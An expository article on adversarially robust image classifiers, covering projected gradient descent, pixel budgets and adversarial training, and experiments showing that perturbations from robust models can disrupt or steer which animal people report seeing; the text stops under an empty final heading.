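# Image edits from adversarially robust networks that change what people report seeing

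## Perturbations, pixel budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to make an image classifier (a neural network that assigns pictures to categories) give a wrong answer. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny perturbations can fool ordinary classifiers. In the best-known example, a perturbation changes a network's answer for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that this perturbation changes each pixel by less than one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

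A person who looks at the altered panda still reports a panda, but other small changes to pixels can alter what people report. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that the effect depends heavily on which network computes the change. Most people named a different object when the perturbation came from a robust model, meaning a network trained to keep its answer when someone perturbs the image. Perturbations of the same size from a standard model, which is trained on unaltered images, left people's answers almost unchanged. For years before this study, most researchers had assumed that small changes to pixels do not alter what a person sees.

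### From pixels to a gradient

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Image files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1.

A classifier passes this list through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations and outputs one score for each category. The constants in the chain are the network's weights. The network turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If the correct category receives probability p, the network's loss on that image is −log p (the cross-entropy loss), which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p nears zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss over a large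 set of labelled pictures. For most of the networks discussed here, that set is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

The same calculus works on the image if the weights are held fixed. Slightly raising the red value of a single pixel moves the loss up or down by some small amount. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels lists this rate of change for each of the 150,528 pixel values, and a single backward pass through the network computes the whole list, which can then be displayed as a picture. That picture tends to look like noise for a standard model but often has structure that a person can recognise for a robust one.

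Small changes can have a large effect when they follow the gradient. If g is the gradient and δ is the perturbation, adding δ to the image changes the loss by approximately the dot product g · δ, which is the change in each pixel value times its rate, summed over all pixel values. For a perturbation of fixed length, this sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, which makes every product positive. In a random perturbation of the same length, positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the sum is typically smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. As long as the approximation holds, noise would have to be hundreds of times larger to change the loss as much.

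### Projected gradient descent

The approximation holds only for very small steps, because a network's loss curves as the image changes. The usual remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each, while keeping the total change below a ceiling, the pixel budget ε. An untargeted attack on an image x with category y looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most within the budget:

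maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. It is ordinary straight-line distance, in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate solution by repeating one update:

δₖ₊₁ = Proj( δₖ + η ∇L(x + δₖ, y) )

∇L is the gradient at the current altered image, and η sets the length of the step. If the new perturbation is longer than ε, the projection, Proj, multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shrinks it to the edge of the budget and keeps its direction. Otherwise, Proj leaves the perturbation unchanged. Once the perturbation has reached the edge, further steps mostly improve its direction.

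A targeted attack needs one change of sign. The attacker picks a category t in advance and lowers the loss for t:

δₖ₊₁ = Proj( δₖ − η ∇L(x + δₖ, t) )

An untargeted attack drives the image away from its original category without specifying a new one. When the aim is to change the label that people choose, the corresponding terms are disruption, where any other label is a success, and targeted modulation, where only one specified label is. Gaziv and colleagues worked with nine animal categories, so each starting image got one disruption perturbation and eight targeted ones. They ran 200 steps of size 0.02 for their smallest budget, 0.1, and 2,000 steps of size 2 for their largest, 50. The network that supplies the gradients is called the guide model. The calculation uses no information about human vision, whether recorded answers or an experimenter's judgement of which edits look convincing.

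PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how much this matters by restarting the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended on different peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no high outliers. A much higher peak could still exist, but gradient-based methods seem unlikely to find it.

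### How large a budget is

Dividing an ℓ2 budget by 388, the square root of the number of pixel values, gives the root-mean-square change per value on the 0-to-1 scale. Multiplying that by 255 converts it to grey levels. A budget of 3, a common choice for training robust models, comes to about 2 grey levels. A budget of 30 comes to about 20, which is plainly visible in clear sky but easy to overlook in foliage. Gaziv and colleagues measured the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, so a change of 30 is less than a quarter of that distance.

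Many papers instead measure perturbations with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. For example, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied robust models trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, which allows each value to change by at most 4 grey levels. The ℓ2 size of such a perturbation is greatest when all 150,528 values change by the full 4 levels, which gives 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. The table converts the limits that matter most for experiments on people, assuming a 224 × 224 image.

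| Limit or distance | Change per pixel value, in grey levels | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 | at most 2 | at most 3.0 |
| ℓ2 budget of 3 | 2.0 (root mean square) | 3 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | at most 4 | at most 6.1 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | at most 8 | at most 12.2 |
| ℓ2 budget of 30 | 19.7 (root mean square) | 30 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 32/255 | at most 32 | at most 48.7 |
| Two unrelated photographs | about 85 (root mean square) | about 130 |
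| All black against all white | 255 | 388 |

These conversions are upper bounds, and the two kinds of limit are not interchangeable. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each value, so a large total change has to be spread across many values. An ℓ2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, so the change can be concentrated in a small area. Since 30² = 900, an ℓ2 budget of 30 is enough to turn 900 values from 0 to 1. At three values per pixel, that would turn a black square of about 17 × 17 pixels white. The same budget could instead shift every value in a square of about 58 × 58 pixels by 0.3, or about 77 grey levels.

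Some ℓ2 budgets are large enough to replace a small object in an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change of 22. Random noise of exactly the same size left both animals as they were. Perturbations of equal ℓ2 size can therefore change what a person sees by different amounts, and "small" in this literature always means small by a measure that ignores content.

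### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a robust model is to attack it throughout its training. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ denotes the network's weights, and the average runs over the training images x with their labels y. The inner maximisation is the untargeted attack described above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. The program takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each against the current weights, pairs the perturbed images with their original labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on those pairs. It then computes new attacks for the next batch, because perturbations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

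Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attacked images as ordinary training data. For smooth functions, a weight change that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. The quality of the attack mattered more, since networks trained against a single-step attack with a large budget learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

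The budget in the formula is the training budget, which need not match the pixel budget of the images that people later see. Gaziv and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network design, at ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Training took about eight days on four high-end processors. They used these models to make perturbations with pixel budgets up to 50, so a model trained on perturbations no larger than 3 might be used to make one ten times that size.

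Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on unaltered ImageNet pictures falls from 75.8% to 56.1% as the perturbation budget used in training grows. Larger networks and longer training have since recovered much of the loss. The four robust models that Reznik and colleagues chose for their high performance label 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under a strong set of attacks at the training limit, their accuracy drops to between 42.2% and 62.3%. "Robust" is a comparative term, and an attacker with a somewhat larger budget can still change a robust model's answer for most images.

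### The assumption about people

The training formula keeps the label y fixed while δ ranges over the whole budget, so it penalizes the network for any change of answer within that distance of a training image. This makes sense only if no image within that distance belongs to another category. Because people's judgement defines the categories, the formula rests on the assumption that nobody would rename a picture after a change within the training budget.

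Mądry and colleagues wrote that they chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity". In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) treated matching human perception as the purpose of the method. They argued that if the designer picks perturbations that people are robust to, the trained model will share more of its invariances with human perception and will be pushed towards similar features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) makes the same argument. The model thus acquires a human trait through the designer's belief about what people ignore, without any human data.

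Two kinds of evidence supported the belief at budgets well beyond 3. One was an experiment with random noise, reported in the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the study by Gaziv and colleagues. People sorted pictures into nine categories and misclassified 11.6% of unaltered images and 13.4% of images with random noise of ℓ2 size 30, a difference well within the margin of error.

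Other evidence came from perturbations produced by standard models. Elsayed and colleagues flashed pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds and found that perturbations of up to 32 grey levels shifted people's choices towards the networks' wrong answer, though people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and asked which of two altered copies of a picture looked more like, say, a cat. At 2 grey levels, people chose the copy perturbed towards that category on about 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%.

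Neither random noise nor perturbations from standard models are enough to show that people are stable under *any* small change to an image. That claim covers the worst direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and random noise almost never points in a direction that matters for a network or a person. Perturbations from a standard model are a better test, but they explore only the directions to which standard models are sensitive. A direct test would follow the gradient of a person's own category judgement, which nobody can compute.

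There were also reasons to expect the assumption to fail. Tramèr and colleagues considered, for each image, the distance to the nearest image that people would put in another category. A model trained with a budget above that distance must ignore a change that people notice, while one trained with a smaller budget may still react to larger changes in other directions that people do not care about. No single budget avoids both errors unless the distance measure agrees with human categories, and they proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

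Their demonstration used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. One robust model was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit. For 88% of them, at least seven in ten human judges agreed on a new digit, and the model matched the human answer on only 12%, about chance level. However, a limit of 0.4 is about 100 grey levels, so the result demonstrates the principle but provides little evidence about photographs at a budget of 3.

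Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came closer to normal practice. They attacked their best robust model on CIFAR-10, a test set of 10,000 pictures only 32 pixels wide, at the customary ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 2,629 pictures. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled all of these, and by the team's criterion 727 no longer matched their original labels. In 39% of the 727, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network. Three judges from the team itself are a small sample, and pictures this small are hard to read even unaltered, so some of the judges' errors had nothing to do with the attack. Still, they scored about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, and roughly 7 in every 100 test pictures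 seem to have lost the category that the benchmark still counted as correct, at a limit the field had long treated as safe.

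## Pushing reports away from the original category

Gaziv and colleagues tested the assumption that people's reports stay stable within the edit budget on a larger scale, using full-size photographs and 119 participants from outside the team. They edited the photographs by following a network's gradient in place of a person's, then asked people what they saw. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because people might be stable or the network might be a poor stand-in for them. A positive result is much more informative, because if people stop naming the original object, their reports are not stable in every direction within the budget, even if the network is flawed in other ways.

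### Guide models, pictures and task

The four guide models were a standard ResNet-50 and the three robust versions with training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. All four had the same architecture and training images, so any difference in their effects on people is probably due to adversarial training.

The starting photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs or insects. Each category merges several finer ImageNet classes, and "dog" covers 118 breeds, so participants did not need to know rare species, and an edit that turned a beagle into a poodle would not count as a disruption. The team ran the untargeted attack at 14 pixel budgets between 0.1 and 50, using the same starting photographs for all four guide models.

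Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To enter the study, they had to pass a 100-trial test of simple object recognition, with at least nine correct answers out of ten on its catch trials, which are questions that anyone paying attention should get right. A session in the main experiment had 130 trials:

- 10 warm-up trials with unaltered photographs
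- 100 main trials with pictures that were in most cases perturbed
- 10 reference trials with unaltered photographs
- 10 catch trials with a blue circle or triangle, for which "circle" and "triangle" replaced two of the animal labels

After the warm-up, the remaining trials came in random order. In each, the participant pressed a button at the centre of the screen, and a picture appeared there for 200 milliseconds. It covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, or roughly 6 centimetres viewed from 60 centimetres away. A blank grey screen followed for another 200 milliseconds, and then nine labelled buttons appeared in a ring, in a new order each time. The participant chose the label that best described the picture, with no time limit.

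A 200-millisecond display allows one glance, because the eyes take about that long to start moving to a new point. Many experiments with brief displays also use a mask, a pattern shown just before or after the picture to cut visual processing short. Gaziv and colleagues didn't use one, so participants could keep processing the picture after it disappeared. Participants saw a black cross when they gave a wrong answer on an unaltered photograph. They generally got no feedback on perturbed pictures, which kept them from learning to give either the original label or the network's new one.

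The analysis included only pictures that at least two people had judged. Two answers are weak evidence about any single picture, so the results below are averages over many pictures and people.

### Correcting for lapses of attention

A network classifies every picture it receives, while a person occasionally looks away and presses a button at random. Gaziv and colleagues estimated how often each participant did this and corrected for it. Let γ be the participant's lapse rate, N the number of labels (nine), and p the probability that the participant would choose a given label when paying attention. If lapses produce random choices, the observed probability p′ is

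p′ = p(1 − γ) + γ/N

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (p′ − γ/N) / (1 − γ)

γ comes from the catch trials. An attentive person gets all of them right, so p is 1 there and the first equation reduces to γ = (1 − p′) / (1 − 1/N).

Suppose a participant answers nine of the ten catch trials correctly. The lapse rate is then 0.1 / (8/9), or about 11%. If the same participant chooses the original category for 20% of the perturbed pictures, the corrected figure is (0.20 − 0.0125) / 0.8875, or 21.1%. The participant's disruption rate falls from 80% to 78.9%.

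Ten catch trials give a coarse estimate of the lapse rate, since a single mistake changes it by 11 percentage points. However, the estimate has little effect on the results. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports a median lapse rate of 0% and a mean of 4.9%. Correcting for lapses also slightly lowers the disruption rate whenever people still choose the original category more often than chance, so the correction cannot have created the main result.

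### How often people dropped the original category

When the guide model was trained at a budget of 3, perturbations with a pixel budget of 30 led to about 90% of people's reports no longer naming the original category. Perturbations of the same size from the standard model had almost no effect. The models trained at budgets of 1 and 10 were both less effective at a given pixel budget than the one trained at 3, although the model trained at 10 produced a broadly similar pattern. Raising the training budget therefore helps only up to a point, and a later section discusses why.

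People also misclassified 11.6% of unaltered photographs in the team's noise experiment, so the perturbation accounts for a little under 80 points of the 90% figure. Someone who picked one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original category 8 times in 9, or 89% of the time. At a budget of 30, then, people chose the original label about as often as they would have by chance.

People might stop reporting the original category because the perturbation ruins the picture and leaves them guessing, or because it makes the picture look like some other animal. Both would raise the disruption rate, but the team's targeted experiments can distinguish between them.

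Although the standard model had a near-zero effect here, such perturbations did sway people in the two-copy comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2024), where much of that work took place, summarised the influence as real but subtle. A choice among nine animals is a much less sensitive measure, because someone who finds one picture of a dog very slightly more cat-like than another will still call both dogs. The two results are therefore compatible, and the gap between standard and robust guide models remains very large.

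### The guide, its surrogate and people

Gaziv and colleagues tested the guide model, a surrogate model and people on the same perturbed pictures. The surrogate had the same design, training data and training budget as the guide, but started training from different random weights.

Comparing people directly with the guide would be unfair. The attack adjusts the picture for hundreds of steps against the guide's exact weights, so part of its effect comes from quirks specific to that network. Nobody can run such an attack on a person's visual system. The surrogate is a fairer comparison because, like the participants, it is tested on perturbations optimised against the guide.

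Standard surrogate models changed their answers at very small budgets, while people barely reacted at any budget up to 30. For the robust models, guide and surrogate agreed more closely, which suggests that less of the perturbation's effect depended on quirks specific to one network. People's answers changed in broadly the same way as the surrogate's, but at larger budgets. With a training budget of 3, people needed a perturbation about twice as large in ℓ2 norm as the surrogate did for the same rate of disruption.

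The factor of two may overstate how much more stable people are. Unlike people, the surrogate shares its architecture and training photographs with the guide. Some of the budget probably goes into changes that affect this family of networks but not people. A model closer to human vision would use less of the budget on such changes, and might disrupt people's reports with a smaller perturbation. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their disruption rates as lower bounds on what is possible within each budget.

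The result also contradicts only part of the original assumption. The strong disruptions occurred at budgets well above the training budget of 3, and the headline figure comes from a budget of 30. They show that people are not stable out to 30, but provide much less evidence about budgets within the training range. Gaziv and colleagues point out that success at these larger budgets was not guaranteed, because adversarial training places no direct constraint on the network there.

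### Random noise and longer viewing

The noise experiment makes it unlikely that the size of the change alone confuses people. The team drew a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution, scaled the pattern to the chosen ℓ2 size, and clipped any result outside the range from 0 to 1. The error rate was 13.4% with noise of size 30 (standard error 3.0 points) and 11.6% on unaltered photographs (standard error 2.6 points). If the two estimates are independent, the data are consistent with a true increase of up to about 10 points, still a small fraction of the effect of the robust model's perturbations.

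Another possibility is that people answered from a hurried first impression. The effect Elsayed and colleagues found with very brief displays generally disappeared when people had unlimited time. If the new effect works the same way, it should fade as the display gets longer and people have time to correct themselves.

Gaziv and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of the pictures at a pixel budget of 20, with displays from 17 to 800 milliseconds. Disruption rates stayed largely stable from 100 milliseconds upwards, and the shortest displays raised them modestly or not at all. The 800-millisecond display is more than ten times as long as the one in the earlier experiment, and gives a person time for several glances at different parts of a picture. Participants also didn't have to rush their answers, since the buttons stayed on the screen until they chose. Haste is therefore a poor explanation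 for the disruption. The experiment does not establish what people would answer after studying a picture for a minute, or with the original beside it.

### Whether a budget of 30 is small

Gaziv and colleagues call perturbations up to 30 "low-norm" because random noise of that size barely affects people's reports and the distance between unrelated photographs is much larger. Neither fact shows that a change of 30 is hard to see.

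Random noise is a lenient standard because most of it cancels out. At an ℓ2 size of 30, each pixel value shifts up or down by about 20 grey levels, independently of its neighbours. Averaging over a block of 10 × 10 pixels divides that shift by √100, leaving about 2 grey levels. The shapes that identify an animal are usually larger than such a block, so they stay recognisable. A perturbation of the same size that shifts the whole block in one direction still changes its average by about 20 grey levels, so it can darken an ear or draw the edge of a shell.

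People also notice a change much more easily than they are misled by it. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, wanted perturbations that people could not see. They chose an ℓ2 size of 5, one-sixth of a budget of 30, because it was below the threshold for detecting noise in pilot data.

A larger survey, in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), supports this. It tested how well 330 people could spot perturbations in 224 × 224 photographs of birds. Each participant saw examples of altered and unaltered pictures, then judged 50 more. People did poorly at ℓ∞ limits of 1/255 and 2/255. Most spotted the perturbations at 4/255, and more than 80% did so at 8/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 size of at most 12.2. These participants knew to look for alterations,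 whereas people naming animals after a brief glance were not asked to do so. Even so, it would be surprising if an attentive viewer missed most perturbations of size 30.

No single size of edit marks the border of visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes a test in which ten participants each saw 40 pictures produced by four attack methods at a shared ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick half of the pictures, these figures rank the methods but do not measure absolute detection rates.

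Another test in the same paper mixed perturbed and clean pictures. With perturbations limited to 8/255, participants labelled only 27.4% of the perturbed pictures as perturbed, compared with more than 80% in the bird survey at the same limit. The pictures, attacks and instructions differed between the two studies, so the attack method may not fully explain the gap.

Some measures are designed to track appearance better than a norm does, but they only partly solve the problem. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports the distortion of its perturbed images on LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two images look. At a limit of 8/255, distortion averaged 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so it varied widely among images with the same limit. *RAID* also warns that a low score on such a scale does not mean a perturbation is invisible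 to people. Only a test on people can establish that, and Gaziv and colleagues asked their participants what a picture showed, not whether it looked altered.

The table compares these sizes. The goldfinch is the example from Tramèr and colleagues in the previous section. The last row comes from *L-WISE*, in which Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) ran photographs through three ordinary programs for improving contrast and lighting.

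| Change to the picture | ℓ2 size | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the pilot by McNeal and Ratan Murty | 5 | Below the threshold for noticing it |
| Attack on bird photographs at 4/255 | at most 6.1 | Most people spotted it |
| Attack on bird photographs at 8/255 | at most 12.2 | More than 80% spotted it |
| Pineapple in place of a goldfinch | 19 | A different object |
| Random noise | 30 | Error rate of 13.4%, against 11.6% without noise |
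| Perturbation from the standard model | 30 | Almost no change in category reports |
| Perturbation from the robust model trained at 3 | 30 | About 90% of reports no longer gave the original category |
| Three ordinary enhancement programs | 26, 43 and 106 on average | No significant change in accuracy |

The experiment's result holds even if the perturbations were visible, because the four guide models perturbed the same photographs by the same amount and the participants did the same task throughout. If size alone changed people's answers, random noise and the standard model's perturbations would have changed them too. One of the enhancement programs also changed pictures by 106 on average without making the animals significantly easier or harder to name. People's answers depended on the direction of the change, and the robust models produced changes in directions that affected those answers.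 The comparison between people and surrogates also holds, because both classified identical pictures.

The objection does weaken the stronger interpretation that people are fooled by changes they cannot see, since participants may have clearly seen that a picture looked strange. They also may not have been making mistakes. The disruption rate counts every departure from the original label as an error, but if an edit gives a dog frog-like eyes and skin, "frog" may be a reasonable description.

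It was already known that some changes within the limit of 30 can alter what people see. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge special cases such as the goldfinch that became a pineapple, but that edit depended on a person choosing a suitable photograph and a suitable replacement. The robust model's gradients led to effective changes for most of a random sample of photographs, without anyone choosing the photograph or the replacement. This finding is more important, and it holds despite the objection about visibility.

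Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby images "wormholes", because a short step in pixel space takes a person to a distant category. They leave open whether every photograph has one and whether the same ones work for everybody. Their data provide little evidence about differences between people, because as few as two people judged each picture.

### Other networks and later tests

The experiment used only one network architecture, and Gaziv and colleagues suggested testing others in future work. The closest follow-up is in an appendix to a paper by Talbot and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo. They compared six guide models at a pixel budget of 20, using 16 animal categories and participants from a different online platform. Their edits pushed pictures towards the correct category, so they tested the same dependence on the guide model in the opposite direction.

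The four networks were the same ones used in the 2023 study, and they ranked in the same order. Perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 had a negligible effect, and a training budget of 3 worked better than 1 or 10. This agreement shows that the pattern holds for new people and a new task, but not that it would hold for newly trained networks.

One of the two additional guide models was a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, a method that pastes patches of one training picture into another. CutMix makes a network somewhat harder to attack without adversarial training, but perturbations from this model did not significantly improve people's accuracy. The other model was an adversarially trained XCiT, a vision transformer. It divides a picture into square patches and relates them to one another, whereas ResNet-50 slides small filters across the picture. Perturbations from the XCiT improved people's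 accuracy about as much as those from the robust ResNet-50.

The transformer's gradients tend to carry a grid pattern that follows the borders of the patches. To suppress this, Talbot and colleagues averaged the gradient at each step over ten copies of the picture, each randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly blanked out. They also used twice as many steps as for ResNet-50. Even with these adjustments, the result is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the ResNet design.

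Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a much less formal test with a different kind of attack-resistant classifier. The classifier combines predictions from all 54 layers of a larger ResNet and uses several resolutions of each picture. Fort attacked it at the usual limit of 8/255 and showed two successful attacks to a lecture audience in November 2024, along with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience called a perturbed house a road and a perturbed sea a mountain, as the classifier had. Two pictures chosen for a lecture cannot establish how often this happens, but they are consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that many of the judges' errors at the same limit matched the network's.

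Tests between networks show a similar asymmetry across more designs. McNeal and Ratan Murty computed perturbations of size 5 with models that predict brain responses from a network's internal activity, then applied each perturbation to all the other models. Perturbations from standard models strongly affected their source model but had little effect on the others, including other standard models. Those from robust models carried over better, although they still affected their source model most. The standard model's edits had little effect on people, and such edits often fail on other networks too.

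Reznik and colleagues accept that perturbations from robust models affect people, but argue that a partial correspondence between networks and people is enough to produce the disruption result. An edit can change someone's answer by strengthening a few features that the person and the network both use, even if the two would disagree about many other pictures.

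## Steering reports to a chosen category

The targeted half of the 2023 experiment tested whether a perturbation can lead people to a particular wrong label or only makes them guess. Gaziv and colleagues took photographs from all nine animal categories and perturbed each one towards each of the other eight. Participants did the same nine-button task as before, with the same correction for lapses, but an answer counted as a success only if it matched the category chosen in advance.

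People chose the target category about 60% of the time when the guide model had a training budget of 3 or 10 and the pixel budget was 30. Random guessing would give 11%. People misclassify 11.6% of unaltered photographs, so they would choose any particular wrong label only about 1.5% of the time if those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong labels. Perturbations from the standard model had no targeted effect.

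The 60% success rate for steering is lower than the 90% rate for disruption partly because steering is harder. When the target is "crab", an answer of "turtle" counts as a failure even though the person no longer reports a dog.

### One dog, eight targets

One published example starts from a photograph of a dog. To steer it towards "bird", the program runs targeted projected gradient descent on the robust model trained at a budget of 3. At first the model gives "bird" a probability close to zero, so the loss for that category is large. The steps change the image to reduce this loss while keeping the total change within 30.

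The program does the same for the other seven categories, starting from the same photograph of a dog. Each of the eight edited pictures is at most 30 from that photograph, so no two of them can be more than 60 apart, which is less than half the typical distance between unrelated photographs. If the dog already looked a little like a cat, that might explain success with "cat", but not with "fish", "crab" and "insect" as well.

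Gaziv and colleagues summarised the answers for all the start pictures in a confusion matrix, a grid that pairs each target with the labels people chose. If each row is a target and each column is a label, precise steering puts most of the answers on the diagonal, where target and answer match. The robust model's matrix shows this pattern. If the perturbations only spoiled the pictures, every row would look much the same. If they gave every picture a vaguely frog-like texture, the "frog" column would fill up whatever the target was.

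The averages roughly show how specific the steering was. The target received 60% of answers, and the other eight labels shared 40%, an average of 5% each. People therefore chose the target about twelve times as often as the average alternative, although the original category probably took more than an equal share of the 40%.

### Blending in a real picture

A simpler way to make a dog look like a crab is to mix in a photograph of a crab. Gaziv and colleagues used this as a baseline. They drew a random photograph t from the target category and moved the start picture x along the straight line towards it:

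x + α(t − x), with α small enough that α‖t − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 allows an α of about 0.23. The blended image is then 77% dog and 23% crab, and looks like a faint double exposure. At every budget up to 30, people shown blended images chose the target category at the baseline rate.

Blending in real crab pixels is therefore not enough, even when the change is just as large. Much of the change in a blend falls on the background and on parts of the crab that land in unhelpful places. The robust model's gradient depends on what is already in the picture, so the same amount of change can go into edits that make a crab more likely there. The baseline is weak, though, because the program picks the second photograph at random and doesn't line it up with the first. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of only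 19. Gaziv and colleagues showed that robust gradients work better than a naive edit, but they did not compare them with a skilled human editor.

They also ranked the methods by the smallest budget at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time. The model trained at 3 ranked first, followed by the model trained at 10, blending, the model trained at 1, and the standard model. Because this measure is based on the budget at which steering begins, it can separate the top two methods even though both were highly effective at a budget of 30. The order of the bottom three matters less, since even blending, the best of them, had no effect within the tested range.

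All of these models learned to resist perturbations limited by the ℓ2 norm. Gaziv and colleagues also tried models trained with an ℓ∞ limit and found their steering considerably weaker. When they kept the ℓ2-trained model and changed only the limit on the image edits, the two limits seemed about equally effective, though ℓ2 gave slightly cleaner images. They compared the images by eye and did not measure people's choices. Measuring those choices would be worthwhile because many widely used robust models, including the four that Reznik and colleagues studied, were trained with an ℓ∞ limit.

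### Other starting pictures

The starting photographs came from the same collection as the guide model's training images, so the steering might have depended on that similarity. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the test at a budget of 30 with three other kinds of starting picture.

| Start picture | Target chosen | Does one of the nine labels fit the start picture? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the nine animals | 60% | Yes |
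| Photographs of the same animals from a different distribution | 51% | Yes |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% | Not necessarily |
| Random noise | 70% | No |

The drop from 60% to 51% is modest, so the method does not depend on ImageNet photographs. The result for arbitrary photographs supports the same conclusion, and the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* includes examples that start from ordinary smartphone pictures.

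Noise gave the highest score, which makes sense because it contains no dog to compete with the new animal, and most of it cancels out over neighbouring pixels. The edits could not have removed all the noise, since a picture in which every value is random between 0 and 1 differs from plain grey by an ℓ2 distance of about 112, nearly four times the budget. Gaziv and colleagues add that for some targets the method often failed to turn noise into a convincing picture. People can evidently pick the intended label without seeing a convincing animal, so the other scores alone don't show that those pictures were convincing either.

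### New targets and mixed targets

The targets so far were categories for which the guide model already produced a score. To go beyond them, Gaziv and colleagues took nine categories from a separate set of animal pictures: goat, koala, lion, lobster, octopus, owl, reindeer, squirrel and zebra. They ran 60 pictures of each through the guide model and averaged the features, meaning the internal numbers from which the network works out its category scores. If f(x) is the list of features for a picture and c is the average for koalas, the program solves

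minimise ‖f(x + δ) − c‖₂² over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 30

Instead of raising the network's score for "koala", this method makes the image's features resemble those of an average koala, which requires no new classifier. Steering remained highly specific, but average success was lower than for the original nine targets. The start pictures were also unfamiliar in this test, so the new targets may not explain the whole drop. At least one target, "lion", was not new to the network, because it is among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

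Gaziv and colleagues then tried to steer reports toward two categories at once. They used four pairs, which were frog and bird, frog and insect, primate and crab, and primate and fish. The loss favoured equal probability on both categories, with an extra term that raised both scores and so made fuller use of the budget. Each participant could press only one button, so perfect success would mean about half the answers named each animal. The results fell short of that, but the robust model often combined features of both animals in a form that people recognised. Gaziv and colleagues report that it did not just put one animal in each half of the picture. Targeting three categories at once was very difficult at a budget of 30, and success depended heavily on the start picture.

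An even split between "frog" and "bird" is hard to interpret because the pooled answers would look the same whether each viewer saw a creature with traits of both or half the viewers saw a frog and the other half a bird.

### The claim about wormholes

Gaziv and colleagues base their claim about "wormholes" on both these results and the disruption rates. The claim requires that the distance in pixel space be short and that the person end up seeing something else. One objection is about whether the change of answer is a mistake, and another is about whether people saw the target at all.

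### Drawing the target

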